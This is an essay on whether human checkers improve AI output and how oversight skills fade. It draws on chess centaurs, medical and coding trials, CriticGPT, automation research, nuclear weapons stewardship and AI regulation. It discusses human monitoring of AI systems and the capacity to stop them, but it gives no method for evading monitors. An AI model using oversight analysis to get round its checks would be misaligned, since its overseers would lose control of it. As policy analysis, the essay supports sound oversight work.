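Edwards won earlier games by finding moves that programs had missed. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Programs could confirm that the move was good only after a person suggested it. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards insists that better computers alone don't explain his recent wins, because programs were still poor at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place.

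He also writes that programs based on neural networks had changed everything within about two years. In one game of the final, he tried to lure an opponent's pawn forward as part of a plan too long for the programs to find. The first part worked, but the rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He tried something else, and the game still ended in a draw.

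Two centaurs could draw even if both people contributed something. Their contributions may be equal, or chess may be a draw whenever both sides play well, leaving a better player no way to win. But a person who could still improve much on a program's moves should sometimes beat an opponent who just copies them. Whatever the reason for the draws, anyone paying for wins would get almost none.

Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once strong programs were involved. Skill in selecting, configuring and tuning the programs began to matter instead. These AI-specific skills later lost most of their value.

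### When should a person overrule the model?

People make a centaur team worse when they waste time, enter the wrong move or overrule good advice, though in theory they never have to, because they can always play the program's move. They can also trust bad advice. In the 2014 tournament, Erdogan Günes gave up a winning attack for an endgame that turned out to be level, because several programs rated the attack as no better than a draw. To do better, Günes would have had to distrust the programs on that move while still trusting them on the dozens where they were right.

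The same problem decides whether anyone adds value by checking a model. Let a be the share of answers that the model gets right. The checker corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The accuracy of the pair is then

a + r(1 − a) − sa,

and her human added value is r(1 − a) − sa. It is positive only if

r/s > a/(1 − a).

A person who is much less accurate than a model can still improve its results if she overrides it only when she feels sure. Suppose the insurer's model files 900 of 1,000 letters correctly, and a clerk working alone would get 700 right. If she replaced the model's answer whenever she disagreed, the pair would score 700. Suppose instead that she intervenes only when she feels sure, perhaps because she recognises an angry regular customer, and that she corrects 40 per cent of the model's 100 mistakes and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its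 900 correct answers. The pair then gets 900 + 40 − 18 = 922 letters right, 22 more than the model alone.

Now the insurer buys better models, and the clerk works exactly as before.

| Model alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Together | Human added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40 | 18 | 922 | +22 |
| 950 | 20 | 19 | 951 | +1 |
| 980 | 8 | 20 | 968 | −12 |

When the model's error rate halves, from 10 to 5 per cent, she has half as many mistakes to correct and slightly more right answers to spoil, so her added value falls by 95 per cent. She breaks even when the model is right about 95.2 per cent of the time, and with the best model she makes the results worse. A half-life calculated from the first two rows would be misleading, because it assumes that her value shrinks towards zero but never falls below it.

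She can stay useful by checking only some of the letters. Suppose the 980-letter model can flag the 50 letters where its confidence is lowest, and these include 10 of its 20 mistakes. If she checks only those, she corrects 4 mistakes and spoils about 1 right answer, for a gain of 3. That is better than a loss of 12, but it leaves her little work. The gain also depends on her keeping her ability to spot mistakes, which she may lose if she seldom uses it.

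People whose strengths differ from a model's can add to its work only if someone can tell where those strengths apply. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) built simulated chess teams from Leela, a very strong program, and Maia, which imitates human players. The teams had high potential to beat either member playing alone, but recognising each partner's relative advantages is harder when one is much stronger than the other.

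### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. But they did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were largest in decision-making tasks. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on how language shapes thinking about AI, adds that people with AI beat people without it in 85 per cent of the studies, so a researcher who never tested the AI alone would usually have reported a success.

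The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, so in those cases the value people added was negative. The clerk's arithmetic gives one reason to expect this loss.

Most of those experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. The automated update that Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026 covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the earlier papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

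This shows that the shortfall wasn't limited to older systems. It doesn't show that people lower the performance of newer models more than they did with older ones, because the confidence intervals for the two reviews overlap widely and the tasks and participants differed. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so studies of the latest models will take a while to appear in it.

The update found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. This also fits the arithmetic, because someone doing a separate part can't spoil the model's answers. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

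People may also do badly in these experiments because they never find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 studies from the 2024 review. Most of them overlooked features that would help people learn, such as telling participants the right answer afterwards. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. People working with AI did better than either alone when they got both feedback and the AI's explanations, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when they got explanations without feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people probably need some experience of when to believe it. The negative averages are therefore a poor guide to what an experienced checker could add.

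### Doctors and diagnostic models

The best-known medical comparison is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. They gave difficult written cases to 50 doctors, who could all use their usual reference sources. Half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the reasoning without knowing which group a doctor belonged to. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the median scores as 74 per cent for doctors without GPT-4, 76 per cent for doctors with it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

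On those medians, the doctors' human added value was 76 − 92 = −16 points. The trial was small, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it ran from 2 to 30 points. It also didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have stuck to their first impressions and rejected correct suggestions, as the clerk does when she spoils a right answer. Or they may have prompted GPT-4 badly and never seen the answers the researchers got. If so, the result is better evidence of the value of prompting skill in 2024 than of the value of medical judgement, and a model that needs less careful prompting would narrow the gap between doctors using it and the model alone.

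People working with a model have done better in other trials. McDuff and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed more accurately with a language model than without one, according to a summary in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*. The doctors' human added value could still have been negative, because they may have been less accurate with the model than the model was alone.

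More recent models are often better than doctors at naming the most likely diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them on 150 primary care cases. Doctors' first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 57.0 per cent of cases, compared with 66.7 per cent for Gemini, 70.7 for GPT, 74.0 for Opus and 78.7 for Kimi. On a looser measure, which also accepted the alternative diagnoses in the reference answer, doctors reached 85.0 per cent, ahead of Gemini and GPT but behind Opus at 90.0 and Kimi at 91.3. So whether doctors or a model did better can depend on the scoring. The doctors and models worked separately, so we can't tell from these scores what a doctor would add to a model's work.

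In lung pathology, one model leaves people very little to correct. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which AI help multiplied pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.31. Only 0.6 per cent of the assisted diagnoses were wrong where the same pathologist had been right without help. But the model alone was right 97.7 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a pathologist improves on the model's accuracy only if she is more than about 42 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (0.977/0.023 ≈ 42).

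The odds ratio implies that pathologists would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time without AI to match the model's 97.7 per cent when using it. If they were less accurate than that, the trial could report a large benefit from AI even though the model alone would have done better than pathologists using it. That wouldn't settle whether hospitals should let the model work alone, since accuracy on trial cases doesn't address who is responsible for a missed cancer.

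### People who check code with an AI critic

Checking is the work that matters most for human oversight, and OpenAI tested it directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that writes comments pointing out problems in other models' code. They trained it with human feedback, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. They then compared the critic alone, paid human reviewers alone, and reviewers working with the critic.

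The critic alone caught more bugs than the human reviewers did. On mistakes that models had made in ordinary use, evaluators preferred its comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Most of the tasks with these errors didn't involve code, although its makers had trained it to criticise only code.

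Reviewers working with the critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, so they added almost nothing to the number found. They were still useful for rejecting false reports, since the teams reported nonexistent bugs less often than the model did alone.

How much that helps depends on how long a false report takes to investigate. Suppose the critic reports 20 bugs, of which 12 are real, and a reviewer removes 5 of the 8 false reports without removing any real ones. If a programmer needs half an hour to investigate each report, the reviewer has saved the programmer two and a half hours. She is worth employing if her review took less time than that, or if her time is cheaper than the programmer's. With a later critic that makes only 2 false reports, she could save at most one hour.

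Two years later, METR's investigators did similar work on a much larger scale when they checked their agents' findings about the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike the reviewers in OpenAI's experiment, they had no list of known errors to score themselves against, so they couldn't tell how many false findings they had missed.

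## Does relying on AI erode the skills needed to check it?

Most of the doctors, programmers and investigators who have checked AI systems so far learned their trades before AI could do much of their work. If they now practise less, their skills may fade. People who learn with AI from the start may never acquire those skills, and employers may hire fewer beginners.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

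*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, describes industrial plants run by automatic controls. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but they leave the operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and then overcorrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

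Knowledge fades as well, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. The people monitoring the automatic systems at the time had once run the plants by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills.

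Greater reliability makes this worse. Suppose the insurer's clerk checks 200 letters a day. If the model gets 10 per cent of them wrong, she sees 20 mistakes a day and soon learns what they look like. If it gets 0.5 per cent wrong, there is one mistake a day, and she may well miss it among the 199 correct letters. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

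### What airline pilots forget

Some skills fade much faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls) switched off. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they strayed from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on. That difference could easily be due to chance.

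The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 got from arrival to an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment. They made the serious errors because they failed to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what to do next.

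The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. The pilots evidently found it much easier to notice a problem than to work out its cause and respond correctly.

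Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence for it. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so some of these pilots may never have been much better at navigating by hand.

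An older experiment gives more reason to think the forgetting is real. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency in 1971 and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

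In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients.

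The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The fall was probably not due to chance alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they had already mastered the skill.

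But Budzyń and colleagues had no control group of similar clinics without AI, so their before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. If detection at such clinics had fallen from 28 to 24 per cent over those months, about four of the six points would have had another cause.

The clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Three months is also a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits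 instead.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so if nothing else had changed, the Polish doctors should have reached about 36 per cent with its help, but they reached only 25.3 per cent. The doctors may have looked less carefully even with the AI on, but a heavier workload or different patients could also have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

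A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The table shows how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

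| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who use AI on some days may look less carefully on the others, but return to their old habits once they stop using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors still had the ability but were paying less attention, which would have been just as bad for their patients.

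The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some harm from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of medical AI, treats before-and-after results like the Polish one as a signal that needs further testing, and the Norwegian results support that caution.

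### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers have tested this with random assignment. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

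The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how. More than half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the AI users scored lower at every level of experience. So this problem can also affect experienced programmers when they are learning something new.

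The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and identified six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
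| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI and took no longer on the tasks. The people who had AI fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway, so the table doesn't prove that teaching others to ask the same questions would raise their scores.

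The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the comparison group used AI despite being told not to, and the researchers eventually moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

A later experiment with coding agents found a similar problem. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and extended it without the agent.

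The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but their understanding of their code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They did slightly better at extending it, but only because they started with more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. Students who pasted the instructions in as prompts or automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand their code least.

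This study doesn't exactly replicate the Trio experiment, because both groups had some AI help and the questions tested understanding of one program, not a skill that carries over to others. But it shows that reviewing an agent's edits can be a poor substitute for writing code. With the agent, novices also submitted code as accurate as that of students with more background knowledge, though they understood it less well. An employer who looked only at the finished programs couldn't tell which students would be able to check an agent's work.

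Developers' own accounts are more mixed. In the survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often went through code step by step and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI, so they may still get some of the practice that the Trio users missed.

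Beginners may also be learning less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior developers, 12 of whom described no longer needing to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and overall design. Most thought learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error, though some made a rule of never using code they didn't understand.

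### Will there be enough beginners?

People can only learn on the job if someone hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in occupations less exposed to AI. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

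The 19 per cent is a gap between employment in the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed ones would only have to fall from 100 to about 89 to produce the same gap. Employers can also cause such a fall just by hiring fewer people.

The gap has widened steadily since the first version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which reported a 13 per cent relative decline. That figure was adjusted for shocks affecting whole firms, so it may not measure exactly the same thing as the 19 per cent figure, and we shouldn't calculate a growth rate from the two.

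Pandemic hiring may also explain part of the gap. Many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and companies that stop hiring usually shut out beginners first. Controlling for firm-wide shocks accounts for companies that cut every kind of job equally, but not for those that hired too many programmers and now cut only programmers. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, which makes the pandemic a less convincing explanation, but payroll records can't show why an employer didn't hire someone.

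Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than the tricks people pick up through experience (as described in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). That would explain why only young workers fell behind. It would also recreate Bainbridge's problem for a whole profession, because employers would still want experienced people while giving fewer beginners the chance to gain experience. Each firm has little reason to fix this, since someone it trains can leave for a competitor. But entry-level employment has grown in jobs where AI mainly helps workers instead of replacing their tasks.

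Enrolment in American computer science programmes also fell in autumn 2026, and someone who started a four-year degree then won't graduate until 2030. Students may be responding sensibly to a shortage of entry-level jobs, but employers who want more programmers by 2030 will have fewer graduates to choose from.

Even a large fall in hiring takes a long time to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession takes in 100 beginners a year, who need ten years to become experts and then work for another 30. It therefore has 3,000 experts. If its intake permanently falls by 19 per cent, the number of experts doesn't change for the first ten years. It is about 6 per cent lower after twenty years and 19 per cent lower only after forty. AI will probably change the demand for human checkers long before that, so in the next few years what the remaining beginners learn matters more than how many there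 are.

### How far does this carry over to supervising AI?

None of these studies followed annotators or red-teamers whose work AI had taken over. The programming experiments come closest, because anyone who checks a model's code has to read and debug it. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with that in mind, but they didn't ask people to find mistakes in a model's work, and neither did Balepur and colleagues.

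The endoscopy studies are less directly relevant because they measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off. People who supervise AI seldom have to do the whole job without it, but they do have to catch what it missed. A doctor could become slightly worse at finding growths unaided while learning which ones the AI tends to overlook.

The pilots' hand-flying held steady, but they struggled to keep track of a process and work out why something looked odd. Supervising AI relies heavily on those two abilities and requires almost no hand-eye skill, so the results are more worrying than the steady hand-flying suggests. A supervisor could similarly notice a strange result from an agent but fail to find the cause.

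When a model is already accurate, even a small loss of skill can mean that a checker does more harm than good. The clerk who checked the insurer's letters corrected as many as she spoiled when the model was right about 95.2 per cent of the time. If lack of practice means that she corrects only 30 per cent of its mistakes instead of 40, that break-even point falls to 93.8 per cent. With the model that files 950 of 1,000 letters correctly, she would now correct 15 letters and spoil 19, a net loss of four letters compared with her earlier net gain of one.

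People who supervise AI also have to deal with a system that keeps changing. A pilot who practises in a simulator regains a skill that still fits her aircraft, but a red-teamer who returns after a year away has to regain her old skills and learn the weaknesses of new models. Someone who works with models every day has an advantage, as long as she finds out when she has misjudged them.

Practice can't solve every problem, however. Bainbridge points out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a human monitor can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The insurer's clerk can check individual decisions, because she can read any letter and decide whether it is a complaint. METR's investigators at OpenAI were closer to the position Bainbridge describes. They could understand any one transcript, but there was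 far too much material for three people to read, however well they had kept up their skills.

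## What would keep human oversight expertise alive?

A person who oversees an AI system needs to know how it tends to fail, understand the subject it is working on, be able to test it and judge the results, and have the authority to stop it. A new model doesn't make all of this obsolete at once. If some parts last, a company or government could pay to preserve those and let people relearn the rest with each release.

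### Which parts outlast a model?

The evidence so far supports only part of the view that knowledge of one model's quirks, tools and typical failures becomes obsolete with that model, while subject knowledge, experimental design, the ability to weigh evidence, and authority last.

| Part of the expertise | What the evidence shows | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing typical failures | Swapping two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, but at most 6% for five models from 2026. Emotional language still misleads the newer models. | Some of it |
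| Subject knowledge | Doctors' first choice was right in 57% of 150 written cases, and four leading models' in 67–79%. | In some subjects |
| Designing tests | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. | So far |
| Weighing evidence | An agent analysing the Hugging Face break-in treated the approval of accomplices as reassuring. | So far |
| Authority to stop a system | OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, but someone has to give the order. | As long as people choose |

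An annotator who learned in 2023 that the order of the answers sways model judges would have little use for that today, but what she learned about emotional language would still help her.

Subject knowledge can become obsolete, because developers pay experts for it to train models. A company can quickly give anyone authority, but that authority does little good if the person can't tell when to use it.

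A direct test would compare two people with the same subject knowledge, one of whom has spent six months checking the old model. Both look for 100 faults that researchers have planted in its work, and then for 100 similar faults in its successor's work. If the experienced checker finds 60 faults and then 45, while the newcomer finds 40 each time, the experienced checker's lead has shrunk from 20 to 5, so three-quarters of the advantage from knowing the old model has been lost. The newcomer's score of 40 measures the skill that doesn't depend on knowing the model. Testing a third person without subject knowledge would show how much of that score comes from knowing the subject.

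People can lose a skill even while it remains valuable. The airline pilots that Casner and colleagues studied had more trouble with judgement than with hand-flying. If overseers are like them, the abilities that models are slowest to replace may also be the ones that people lose fastest without practice.

### Why companies may keep too little of it

Suppose a company's AI system has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that does £500 million of damage, of which the company would bear £50 million. A skilled oversight team costs £2 million a year and would halve the damage. The team is worth 0.02 × £250 million, or £5 million a year, to society as a whole, but only £0.5 million to the company, so a company that considers only its own losses won't pay for it.

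The company might still employ the team if routine work covers most of the cost. If the team also does £1.8 million worth of everyday checking, its emergency skills cost the company only £0.2 million a year, which is less than the £0.5 million they save. If a better model then reduces the value of the everyday checking to £1 million, the emergency skills cost £1 million a year, and the company has reason to disband the team even though the danger hasn't changed.

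This argument can be overstated, because lawsuits, insurance and reputation make companies bear more of the damage they cause, and METR's salaries show that some employers will pay well for rare skills. Companies could also share a team. If 50 companies each faced a 2 per cent annual risk of a serious failure, the team would expect to handle about one a year. That would keep it in practice, and the companies would split the cost. But each company would rather let the other 49 pay, so a shared team would probably need support from a government or donor, or a binding agreement among the companies.

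### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear power have long made people practise skills they seldom need. Under American aviation rules, a pilot carrying passengers must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. To fly by instruments alone, she must have made six instrument approaches and completed some other exercises in the previous six months. She can do much of this in a simulator.

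The rules are easy to follow and enforce, but they mainly preserve the specific skills they require people to practice. A pilot who makes three landings stays used to landing but gets no practice at diagnosing a false airspeed reading, which the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study did badly. A similar rule for AI overseers, such as reviewing 50 transcripts a month, could leave them practiced at reading transcripts in which nothing is wrong, but not at finding problems.

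Reactor operators use simulators of their own plant's control room to rehearse accidents they may never see. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep a licence active, and to take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. American crews typically spend about one week in six in training.

Serious accidents are too rare to show how much skill simulator training preserves. The training also suits reactors better than AI systems, because a control room changes little in ten years. A simulator built around last year's AI model would train people to catch that model's failures, so someone would have to keep adding new failures to it.

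### The upkeep of weapons-design knowledge

Nuclear weapons design is the most expensive precedent. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, so its designers could no longer find out whether a new design worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that part of the designers' knowledge was tacit, meaning that it existed in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. They argued that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

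Their best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb, a history the two sociologists retell in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Some of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

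By the 1990s, American nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions. The designers Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs hadn't removed the need for human judgement, though they had some interest in saying this because they were talking about their own jobs. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling quickly as people retired.

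How fast such judgement fades without tests is uncertain. Weapons scientists who wanted testing to continue estimated as little as three to five years, based on the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, but the estimate also supported the case for their own work.

In 1993 Congress created a stewardship programme to preserve core US competencies in nuclear weapons and set aside $157.4 million for its first year, according to the notes in the United States Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021). The programme pays for simulations and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts spending on stockpile research, technology and engineering at $3.31 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, with $4.57 billion requested for 2027. This spending covers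 weapons design, certification and research on ageing plutonium, so only part of it goes to keeping skills alive.

For this money, the United States seems to have kept its ability to judge its existing weapons. Designers at the Livermore laboratory expressed great confidence in them, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The country got much less practice at designing new ones. Members of a defence advisory board told Congress in 2016 that the laboratories and their contractors had done little integrated design work in 25 years, apart from extending the lives of existing weapons. The following year Congress ordered a design competition for a new warhead, partly to exercise the full set of design skills. In 2026 the spending watchdog GAO was still urging the agency in charge to complete a comprehensive analysis of the programme's workforce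 needs.

In 1992, the physicist Ray Kidder had proposed replacing ageing weapons with identical copies instead. A country that never changes its designs needs less judgement about whether changes are safe. A hospital could similarly keep a well-tested diagnostic model for ten years so that its doctors' knowledge of it stays current, but its patients would miss the benefits of any better models released in the meantime.

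### Legal demand in Europe

Laws can also create demand for overseers, and two articles of the European Union's AI Act do so. Since the Union adopted the Act in 2024, amendments have weakened or delayed the requirements in both articles. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI literate. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy and don't have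 to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. A short online course might now be enough for many employees, but it would probably do little for oversight.

Article 14 asks for much more, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The insurer's letter-sorting model probably isn't one, while a model that sets prices for health insurance is. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the system's supplier must make it possible for the people who oversee it to

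- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control.

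This list resembles the kinds of expertise in the table above, but Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Article 26 makes the companies that use these systems assign oversight to competent, trained people. Neither requires anything like a pilot's recent landings or a reactor operator's annual test, so an overseer could meet the description on her first day and be unable to catch a planted fault two years later.

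The legal demand will also arrive late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other European safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests, they would double about three more times before December 2027.

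### Auditors for six American companies

American demand may arrive sooner. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The commitments Stan lists don't include qualifications for the auditors either.

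There may not be enough qualified people. If each of the six companies releases four major models a year, and five auditors spend three months on each model, the audits would take 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 360 months of work a year, or 30 full-time auditors. METR had only 35 staff in August and was short of suitable recruits, and it is also providing assessors for OpenAI under a separate scheme.

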